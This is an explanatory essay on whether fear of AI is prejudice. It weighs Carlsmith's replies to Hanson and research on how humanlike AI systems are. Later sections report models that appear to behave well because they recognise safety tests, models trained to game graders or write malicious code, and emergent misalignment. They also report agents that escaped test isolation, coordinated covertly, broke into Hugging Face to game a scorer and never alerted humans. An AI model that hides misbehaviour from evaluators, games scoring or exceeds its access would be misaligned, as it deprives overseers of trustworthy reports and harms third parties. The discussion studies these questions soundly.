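Joe Carlsmith answered Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the fourth of his ten essays on otherness and control. In the series introduction, he writes that he finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. He doesn't accept that prejudice explains the fear that AI systems might kill people, but he is much less comfortable with the wish to decide what all later minds will value.

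### Differences that justify fear

One kind of prejudice is to care less about a mind because it runs on silicon. Carlsmith replies that the people who fear AI most don't generally think this way. Yudkowsky, for example, would care about the welfare of a digital mind that had feelings. Carlsmith worries that humanity as a whole will treat such minds horribly, and that writers on AI risk give the problem too little attention. But someone can believe that an AI system's suffering matters and still think it is likely to kill people.

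Some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob is willing to murder and his neighbours are not, they have reason to keep him away from their children and from power. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for someone like Bob, so they should be wary of making this judgement, but tolerance does not require them to ignore a real threat. Carlsmith opens the series with the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent 13 summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they were dangerous.

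Drawing a line between those who get certain protections and those who don't is not prejudice in itself. For example, people may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. Opponents of racism usually accept such lines, but object that racists draw them in the wrong place because they overlook something that all people share. Anyone who likens fear of AI to racism therefore has to show that AI systems share with people whatever matters in the case at hand. If the fear is of violence, what matters is how AI systems will behave when they have the power to harm people.

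Hanson answers that AI systems will behave much as people do, because developers will build them to fill human jobs and the law will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too quickly for both parts of this answer. A system trained to fit into the economy must act in ways that employers like, but it may not want what its human colleagues want. One of the men who cleaned up Treadwell's camp said that Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite problem with AI systems, which will wear human costumes because developers will have trained them to seem human. They may also benefit from seeming more human than they are.

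Good behaviour at work would then reveal little about a system's values. Suppose half of the AI systems a firm might use care about people, and 99 per cent of these behave well during a trial period, compared with 95 per cent of the others. Good behaviour would raise the chance that a system cares about people only from 50 to about 51 per cent. The firm would learn much more from a situation in which the two kinds of system acted differently, but it might not be able to create one safely.

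Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes that law will still protect people when AI systems hold most of the hard power. Law deters theft only if someone enforces it. Suppose a theft brings in $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000. If the police catch 20 per cent of thieves, the average penalty per theft is $2,000, so stealing doesn't pay. If AI systems ran the police and caught only 5 per cent of those who stole from humans, the average penalty would be $500, and stealing from them would pay.

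A defender of Hanson could reply that AI systems would need property law among themselves, and that robbing humans would weaken it. This need might protect humans for a while, particularly if AI systems were as divided as Barnett expects. But groups have often upheld the law among themselves while denying its protection to outsiders. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced one another's property rights while taking land from Native Americans.

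### The boulder and the ancient Greeks

Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will also have very different values. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how much modern values would horrify people of the past once they had thought about them. But he asks what would follow if Hanson were right and, even without AI, human values drifted until our descendants were like the "paperclipper", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and created a world that people today would find worthless. Anyone who cared about the future would then have a reason to influence future humans as well as AI systems. Hanson meant his comparison to ease worries about AI, but it could equally make people more worried about their descendants.

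Someone could try to prevent a worthless future and still leave room for moral progress, so influencing future people doesn't require making today's opinions permanent. It doesn't require brainwashing anyone either. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, a paperclipper, and a bystander diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. The bystander has not altered Sally's mind, because Sally never existed.

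The example distinguishes choosing who will exist from changing someone who already does, whereas Hanson's talk of mind control treats them as the same. It doesn't show that choosing who will exist is always innocent. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, deeply loyal to his regime. The dictator brainwashes nobody, but his conduct still looks like tyranny. Carlsmith also cautions that current AI training is less like diverting the boulder, because engineers repeatedly alter a system that already exists.

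The other test case is the ancient Greeks. People today are glad that the Greeks did not fix the values of all later generations, but Carlsmith thinks this gives us very little reason to leave our own descendants alone. Almost anyone is glad that nobody arranged for a person with different values to exist in their place. If people today carelessly brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had fixed their values.

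He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not fixed our values. Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have changed his mind once someone explained what was wrong with it, then preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. People today may be making similar mistakes, which gives them a good reason for restraint.

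Hanson can't easily use this reason, because he doubts that careful reasoning had much to do with how values changed. On his account, modern values would horrify the Greeks however long they reflected. If people today should still copy the Greeks' restraint, they should let the future develop in ways that would horrify them even if they fully understood it. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

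Hanson might appeal to fairness. Every generation has benefited from earlier ones not controlling it, so perhaps each owes the next the same freedom, even if it would dislike the result. This argument is more promising, but the duty would need limits. Few people would think fairness required them to let beings who maximise suffering come into existence. People would then have to decide which differences in values are bad enough to prevent, and a general appeal to tolerance can't settle that.

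### From distrust of AI to distrust of people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that the usual reasons for distrusting AI systems also apply to people, particularly if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a nearly worthless future is a world in which people have wonderful experiences inside machines but no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such a world. If they still felt that way after long reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as paperclippers too.

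People who agree about almost everything in ordinary life might want completely different futures. Classical utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible and prevent suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both would support hospitals and famine relief, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Classical utilitarians could even disagree with each other about which kind of pleasure is best.

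Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to have many conflicting drives, and their eventual goals to depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this describes human minds fairly well. People's shared biology and upbringing may still lead their values to converge when they reflect, but he considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet properly defended.

Someone who distrusted every difference in values could not trust even his future self. Reading a book or falling in love might change his values slightly, so he would have to seize power immediately, before that happened. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith recommends this. Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting or softening one of the claims that lead to it. Perhaps people's values would converge, or small differences do less damage than Yudkowsky thinks. But if small differences between humans are harmless,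 some differences between humans and AI systems may be too.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that the argument would make ordinary population growth a threat, since every new person has somewhat different values and takes a share of the world's power. A rise from 800 million people to eight billion cuts an average person's share by 90 per cent, but the commenter doubts that people were better off, even in selfish terms, in the smaller world. Humans may likewise be no worse off if there are one day 80 billion agents with human-level abilities, 90 per cent of them AI systems.

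The comparison with population growth shows that having a smaller share of power isn't necessarily a loss, since newcomers can also make everyone richer. According to the comment, though, things could go very badly if the AI systems were warlike, did not become part of human culture or formed an alliance against people. The comparison can't show that AI systems would avoid these problems, because human newcomers begin as children and grow up in the society they will later help to run.

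Carlsmith concludes that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. Human societies have never depended on everyone wanting the same thing. They use checks and balances so that nobody has to rely on how their neighbour would use absolute power. If people would be afraid to give any human that much power, perhaps no one should have it.

He doesn't think having many rival AI systems would be enough. If one wanted staples and another wanted thumbtacks, they might trade or fight with each other after all the humans had died. People who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, but they don't need to rule everyone else.

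### Sharing the world with different values

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine. The first is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The second is that AI systems will gain power and use the universe's resources for things that humans consider worthless. Nearly every society already forbids the first kind of conduct and allows people to defend themselves against it. Ordinary morality is less clear about what people may do in response to the second.

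Carlsmith imagines a group of people who appeared in the 1960s and mainly want to make paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, just as it leaves alone stamp collectors and people who watch bad television. *the technology of liberalism*, an essay that draws on Carlsmith's work, describes the principle as giving each person a sphere of freedom that others may not violate, whatever happens inside it. A strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would have no such reason to leave the boxes alone.

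Now suppose the paperclip-makers are also cleverer and more productive than everyone else. They make the whole society richer, and through fair dealing they come to own most of its wealth. Nobody loses their home, and everyone else has plenty of resources for their projects, but most of the galaxies eventually become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder or invasion because no human owns the distant galaxies. The dispute is closer to a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land, and it doesn't justify the violence that people may use against an invader.

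His view allows different responses to different kinds of conduct.

| What those with different values do | What Carlsmith's view supports |
|---|---|
| Live peacefully and use their own resources for something others find pointless | Tolerance and a share of influence |
| Become dominant by lawful means | Peaceful competition over unclaimed resources |
| Torture or enslave others within their own territory | Intervention to protect the victims |
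| Try to kill or rob people | Force in self-defence |

Respecting such boundaries could also make people safer. Carlsmith thinks humans and AI systems may for a time have roughly comparable power, and that AI systems would then have more reason to cooperate if they expected a fair place in the resulting world. Suppose a rebellion would give an AI system a 5 per cent chance of winning all the world's resources and otherwise leave it with nothing. If the system cared only about the expected amount, it would prefer a guaranteed share of 10 per cent. If its chance of winning rose to 30 per cent, the same offer would no longer be enough. An agreement would therefore need safeguards that still worked as AI systems became stronger.

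Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society needs hard power to defend itself. The main gap in his proposal is that respect for boundaries doesn't supply that power. He also accepts that liberal rules are not neutral, since people have to use their own values to decide what counts as property or abuse, and he doesn't claim that every intelligent mind would agree with those decisions.

Carlsmith does not conclude that people should stop trying to influence the future. Even if everyone obeyed the law, love, joy and even consciousness might gradually disappear. If people gave up all influence, other agents and blind natural processes would determine the future instead. He sees no reason to give natural processes special authority, since they also produced smallpox, dementia and parasitic wasps. The last essay of the series defends some deliberate attempts to improve the world, so that his warnings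 about control don't lead readers to the opposite mistake. In a lecture on the series, he gives the eradication of smallpox as an example of what such attempts can achieve.

### Answering the case for artificial successors

Sutton, Shiller and others who welcome artificial successors may agree that AI could replace humanity and say that this would be an improvement. Showing that fear of AI has nothing to do with prejudice would not prove them wrong, so their view needs a different reply.

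One reply is that nobody can yet confirm that the successors would be conscious. In the earlier example based on Shiller's argument, the artificial beings would have a total well-being of 1,800 billion and the humans 500 billion. If the artificial beings had only a 25 per cent chance of being conscious, their expected total would fall to 450 billion, less than the human total. Waiting would also give people time to learn more before making a choice that might be irreversible.

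Carlsmith treats uncertainty about AI consciousness differently depending on the decision. He leans towards giving sophisticated AI systems some respect even if they might not be conscious, partly because he doubts that current ideas about consciousness are reliable enough to exclude them. But when people decide what kind of world to build with their own resources, he thinks they should try to get whatever matters about consciousness right. Someone can therefore object to mistreating an AI system and still refuse to hand it the future.

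It would not be enough for the successors to be conscious, because they might not value the right things. A conscious paperclipper might turn the galaxies into paperclips and leave very little consciousness in them. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay compares humanity with the Neanderthals, whose disappearance is not much evidence that the world got worse. The commenter thinks what matters is whether some intelligent beings survive who want to increase welfare and can do so.

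This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that only *Homo sapiens* could have a worthwhile future. But it supports only successors who care about welfare, and people who fear misaligned AI doubt that AI successors would. The comparison also relies on asking the winners whether they are glad to have won, so it has the same weakness as asking modern people whether they are glad that the Greeks did not control them.

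Even an ideal successor would have no right to take what belongs to people who are already alive, just as a family has no right to throw an owner out of a house because they would enjoy it more. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian, like a paperclip-maximising AI, would have a reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn matter into happiness. Most people would reject killing everyone, however happy the replacements were.

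Shiller and Sutton both want the change to be voluntary, so this reply doesn't defeat their views, but it does rule out using those views to excuse a violent takeover. The reply also doesn't give humans a permanent claim to everything. Living people have a strong claim to their lives and property and a much weaker one to galaxies nobody has reached.

### Whether shaping an AI's values wrongs it

The writer C. S. Lewis feared something like value lock-in long before modern AI. In *The Abolition of Man*, he imagined that one generation might gain the power to determine the values of every later one. He contrasted older birds that teach young birds to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes the birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought anyone who shaped future people without believing in an objective morality would be like the poultry-keeper, and that those future people would be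 slaves.

Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that choosing what kind of person will exist doesn't force that person's choices once they exist. If you discovered that a powerful being had created you because it foresaw that you would want to pursue your present goals, you would be just as free to quit your job as you were before. Parents also have to influence children who have no settled values yet, so teaching a small child to share doesn't override an existing philosophy.

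These replies work best for a mind that doesn't exist yet or has barely begun to form. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that a system will have its own values, and won't want them changed, before engineers finish training it. Further training would then look much more like brainwashing.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) develops this worry through the case of Emma, an AI system that OpenMind is training. OpenMind controls Emma's goals and beliefs without her knowledge. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief so that she won't fight back. Treating a human this way would generally be wrong, so OpenMind needs to justify doing it to Emma. The paper presents this as a challenge and leaves open whether OpenMind could meet it.

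Conitzer reverses the roles to make the situation easier to feel, imagining ants that align humans. He expects human readers to lament the humans' subservience. The ants may still have a right to protect themselves, since an unaligned human might be very dangerous to them, but the reversal shows how incomplete their point of view would be if they considered only their own safety.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and predicts that imposed values won't last. If an AI system's internal architecture models the system as a moral agent that acts for reasons, the system will reject a list of values that treats it as a mere tool. The paper describes two ways AI might come to share human morality without force. There might be objective moral truths that any such mind could discover, or AI might adopt as its own the moral values that evolved in humans. In the first case, AI systems would disagree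 with people only where people were wrong about morality.

People would be taking an enormous risk if they relied on AIs to acquire good values as they became more intelligent. Yudkowsky and many others expect intelligent minds to keep different goals however much they learn. In his lecture, Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program, which won't start helping the meek no matter how good it gets at chess. He is less certain than Yudkowsky that objective moral truths don't exist, but he doesn't think such truths would excuse force. A Christian, for example, can believe that Christianity is true and still oppose the Inquisition.

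*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) gives the other side's best argument that alignment need not wrong AI. It claims that giving an autonomous system human values redirects its autonomy without reducing it, since the system still decides for itself what to do. But the paper sets aside the fuller, human kind of autonomy, which includes choosing one's own final goals. Its claim is convincing for a system whose only goals come from its makers, but it doesn't answer the case of Emma, who has formed a belief of her own and then loses it.

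Both sides may therefore be right about different systems, or about the same system at different stages of training. Which side is right depends partly on whether the system has interests and a settled point of view, whether it objects to the change, and how the change is made. Carlsmith would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with a thought experiment, but not by directly adjusting his brain. He thinks consent, understanding and the freedom to refuse make a difference.

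Even a serious wrong may sometimes be justified in self-defence. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can only be stopped with a drugged dart that will make him permanently kind, a change he would never agree to. Carlsmith thinks shooting the dart is permissible, and better than a bullet would be. It would be much harder to justify shooting it at a peaceful neighbour because she likes paperclips. By the same reasoning, developers might be justified in retraining an AI system that would otherwise kill people, but not in continuing to retrain it until it was a perfect servant.

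Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison with self-defence is weakened by the fact that developers create the AI systems they may later have to restrain, whereas the bystander did not create the Nazi. If developers could have avoided making a dangerous mind with interests of its own, they are partly responsible for having to choose between harming it and letting it harm others. Yudkowsky advises against creating such minds until people are much better prepared. Without that option, the case for retraining a murderous AI system is strong, but the developers might still owe it something afterwards.

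### What survives of the charge

Hanson's charge has more force against some proposals for using aligned AI than against the fear of a violent takeover. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a very advanced and reliably aligned AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what everyone alive would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act where those wishes agreed. He wanted to include all of humanity, not only the programmers, partly for fairness and partly because he thought programmers should not appoint themselves to decide humanity's destiny.

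Carlsmith asks why this fairness should extend only to humans. If AI systems whose interests matter morally already exist alongside people when the programmers decide, it would be prejudice to leave them out merely because they are not human. The programmers might say instead that the systems' values would make the future worse, but they could say the same about many people. If they applied this reason consistently, they might end up including only themselves.

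People can also be too confident that human values deserve to prevail. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that it isn't obvious what developers should align AI with instead. The record is a good reason not to treat present human preferences as the final standard, but it is no reason to expect an AI system with unknown goals to do better.

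Hanson is right that unfamiliar values alone do not make AI systems enemies, and that people who would exclude peaceful AI systems from any influence need a better reason than the systems' origin. Human rulers should face much of the same distrust. But these points do not make AI systems less likely to kill people. In his lecture, Carlsmith warns against dismissing a danger as unreal because people might use it to justify frightening behaviour. The likelihood of violence depends mostly on how developers build AI systems and whether anyone can predict what those systems will do.

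## How alien present AI systems are

Hanson predicted in Quillette that AI systems would think and act roughly like humans, while Yudkowsky expects them to have goals that few people would share. Researchers can now test parts of this disagreement by comparing the inner workings of AI systems with one another and with human brains, and by studying records of large numbers of AI agents working with little supervision.

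An AI system could be alien in at least four ways. It might represent the world differently from people, hold different values, take what its developers teach it and generalise differently, or behave differently once it has power. A system can be alien in one of these ways and familiar in another. For example, a burglar and a security guard may picture a building the same way but want opposite things, and an honest clerk may become corrupt after being made a minister.

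### Representing the world

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn each word or picture into a long list of numbers called a representation. The numbers work like coordinates, so a network usually places a photo of a spaniel closer to one of a terrier than to one of a bus. If capable networks arranged their representations in completely unrelated ways, most of them would have to be very unlike us.

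The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that both are learning about the same world.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested this on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. It found that the usual measures exaggerate how alike large networks are. Networks that use longer lists of numbers score higher by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

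To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and repeated the comparison many times. If T is the score on the original data and c is the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. For example, if a pair of networks scored 0.5 and c was 0.4, the corrected score would be about 0.17.

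Much of the apparent convergence disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on linear CKA, a common measure that compares the overall layout of representations. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 on a measure that counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Two unrelated networks would share only about 1 per cent of their neighbours. More capable language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which items are close together, though not in how far apart items are. The study used early language models, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, so the figures describe systems several generations old.

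In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that appeared in both trees. Larger models generally shared more links, even after the correction for chance. The agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Each shared link was weighted by exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent keeps 91 per cent of its weight when τ is 1, but less than 0.01 per cent when τ is 0.01.

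*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 AI models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better were also more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models. But the comparison used CKA, the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to favour large networks, and better language models tend to be larger, so part of the 0.89 correlation may reflect size. The study also followed networks through training and found that their likeness to the brain rose before their performance did. Size is less of a problem for this finding, because a network doesn't get larger as it trains.

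*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared the order in which language models and the brain process language, using recordings of brain activity from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' first layers best matched the brain's early responses to the words, and deeper layers best matched its later ones. How closely the order matched depended on the model's size and on how much of the preceding text it could use.

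A philosophical objection applies to all of this work. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same things. Suppose a network reacts the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk. Its reaction might mean "horse", in which case it is wrong about the cows, or "horse or cow at dusk", in which case it isn't. Both readings fit the same internal structure. With a concept such as "harm" or "consent", two minds might agree on every tested example and still disagree about a case nobody had thought of.

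The studies make it unlikely that AI systems have a wholly alien picture of the world. They provide much less evidence about what the systems will do with that picture, because knowing the world well helps a system pursue harmful goals as well as good ones.

### Thinking before speaking

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that one of the company's language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also organises its reasoning somewhat as people do. Their study drew on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness which holds that the brain does most of its work unconsciously. On this theory, a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many parts of the brain can use it.

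Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that a language model was ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in the model's activity would affect the words it might later produce, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The patterns they found, which they call the J-space, account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity, but the model uses them for much more than producing text. When it had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space held first 9 and then 7.

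The researchers could also change these silent thoughts. While the model read a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the matching pre-euro currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept the model from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

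Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. As neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, they have an interest in its success, but they also list important differences between the brain and a language model. Loops in the brain keep a thought active, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers and mostly reacts to what it receives. It also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four in human working memory, but many of the 25 overlapped, and a later analysis put the number of separate ideas at about six.

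Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that models, like people, have limited insight into their own thinking. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. People invent explanations for their own behaviour too. Asking a model or a person what they want is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

Gurnee and colleagues selected the patterns because the model could put them into words, so the patterns were bound to resemble conscious thoughts in that respect. Their usefulness for silent arithmetic and flexible reasoning is better evidence of a likeness, because the selection method did not guarantee it. The researchers take no position on whether the model has any experiences. Cruel people also reason in a workspace, so a humanlike way of reasoning does not imply kind intentions.

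### The values models display

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it to play the part of a helpful assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this second stage. Afterwards, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading a user's message. The J-space also contained "but" when the researchers made the model begin an answer that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

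These reactions are familiar, as one might expect from a character that a network has learnt largely from human writing. They support Hanson's view that AI systems will inherit a lot from us.

Other results are less reassuring. During some safety tests the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these signs of recognition could bring out malicious tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it knows it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and misbehaves in only 1 per cent of those, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Testers would see it misbehave in 2.8 per cent of tests, less than a third of the real rate.

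People also behave better when they think someone is watching, so the same behaviour in an AI system isn't a sign of an alien mind. But it supports Carlsmith's worry that a system's humanlike manner may reveal little about its values.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learnt to exploit the biases of automated graders, and its J-space contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its J-space contained "secretly" and "trick". This is encouraging because investigators can sometimes spot a bad intention before the model acts on it.

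The method describes the model's internal activity using items from the model's own vocabulary, mostly single words or parts of words. It is therefore good at finding deceit, flattery and other motives that people have named, but poor at finding a goal for which no human word exists, so it will tend to make a model look human.

### From narrow lessons to general conduct

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on what it infers from the examples it gets. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without directly training it to behave better when uninterrupted. Its behaviour improved there anyway. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. The model had apparently learned to act on the principles it was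 trained to state.

Narrow training can also produce broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may become hostile or deceitful on subjects unrelated to programming.

Both results suggest that models generalise through broad ideas about character. A model trained to act dishonestly in one field may adopt the character of a dishonest person. People would recognise that idea, but they rarely take it as far as models can. For example, a programmer whose employer told him to write bad code would probably not start insulting his friends. So current models seem to use human concepts to generalise from their training, but not always in the way a human would.

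### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about how AI agents behave together when they have real access to other people's computers comes from an accident. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, all copies of several models. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave one another messages. Many of those agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began to look for ways to get a passing score anyway.

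METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records there. They divided up the work, and some assigned tasks to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the rest useful information.

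The agents broke into a company, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the hidden codes, but they thought the scorer would disqualify anyone who had obtained a code in the wrong way. METR believes that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and label their apparent motives. An agent could have several.

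| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. OpenAI gave them free use of the model and could remove confidential details from their report, though they say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

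The agents generally understood that the attack went beyond their instructions. One refused to join, describing it as malicious. Another asked the group for consent to email a researcher and request access to data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a real person. Such misgivings rarely had much effect. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

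OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and says the agents were running under reduced safeguards. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account as an employee there, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

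### Would other AI systems join forces?

Barnett expects AI systems to be as divided as people, which would make a large plot hard to keep secret. If each recruit had a 2 per cent chance of exposing a plot, as in the earlier example, 700 recruits would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of keeping it secret. Yet none of the 700 agents alerted anyone, so they plainly did not behave like 700 strangers deciding independently.

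This is a serious warning about copies, which were always the hardest case for Barnett's argument, but it is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general. The agents came from one developer and were taking the same test with the same scorer. They had no obvious way to contact a human, and those that thought of doing so didn't look for a way. Other AI systems were not successfully policing them either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The agents' unity might not extend to a rival company's models, or to systems whose owners wanted different things.

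Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. That doesn't mean 90 per cent of all the agents would have joined, because METR studied only those that used the board, and many of them had got there by looking for a way to cheat. If there were 20,000 agents in the whole test, the attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them.

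### Familiar motives, unfamiliar sacrifices

Much of this looks like ordinary cheating. Students who think an exam is unfair may share answers, tell themselves that everyone else is doing it and let a confident organiser take charge. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. People have made similar excuses for far worse conduct.

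The agents' generosity towards one another is less familiar. They shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some gave up their own chance of success for agents they had met only hours before. One noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time, but decided that the benefit to the others justified it. People also make sacrifices for strangers, but seldom to help them cheat in a test. An agent that is one of thousands of copies may have less reason than a person to put its own survival first.

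For people who fear a takeover, the most worrying figure is that 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek these because they are useful for almost any purpose. The incident shows that an aim as modest as passing a test can lead to a break-in at a real company.

But the agents sought access because they thought it would help them pass the test, and METR describes nothing that looks like a wish to rule anyone. One of the main organisers seemed to abandon the attack when it produced nothing useful for the test, although METR can't rule out that the agent's run had ended. The agent's motives were narrow, so the incident is a poor guide to how an AI system with lasting ambitions would behave.

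The incident is also weak evidence of how AI systems would behave if they had real power. Some agents gained wide access to a company's systems, and one of them decided against restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk. But their access lasted only a few days, and people could still shut them out. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Researchers can't safely find out by giving an AI system power that nobody could take back.

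### Likeness is no guarantee of safety

Even if AI systems turned out to be very much like people, they might not be safe, because a human brain and upbringing have not stopped some people from seizing power as dictators. Hanson grants that humans could violently seize property even without AI. Evidence that AI systems resemble people supports his claim that they are no worse than future humans, but it does not show that either would treat us well.

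A population of AI systems could also be dangerous in a way that a human population is not, even if each system resembled a person. Suppose 1 per cent of people would join a violent coup. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, about ten would join, and almost certainly fewer than 30. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular AI model would join, and that all its copies would make the same choice. Among 1,000 copies, the expected number of recruits is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none would join and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 would.

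### Later systems may be less human

Hanson expected AI systems to resemble people because developers would build them to do human jobs. Much of the likeness in present systems seems to come instead from learning from an enormous amount of human writing. That influence may weaken, because developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. A system that learnt mostly in this way would be less likely to pick up human habits that don't help it succeed.

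The Hugging Face incident contains some hints of this. OpenAI describes the research model mainly responsible as highly persistent, which reinforcement on long tasks might well encourage. The agents assumed that the scorer would inspect their actions but not their private reasoning. METR thinks they may have learnt this assumption from training, though they could also have picked it up by reading about the test. They wrote their reasoning in clipped fragments, some of which the investigators could not confidently interpret. Most of it was readable and often remarkably frank, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning.

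None of this proves that later systems will be stranger. Reinforcement learning might leave most of what a model learnt from human text in place, and customers will still want systems they can understand and work with. But the studies of representations used old models, and most of Gurnee and colleagues' findings come from one model that newer ones have overtaken, so these results may not hold for systems trained differently.

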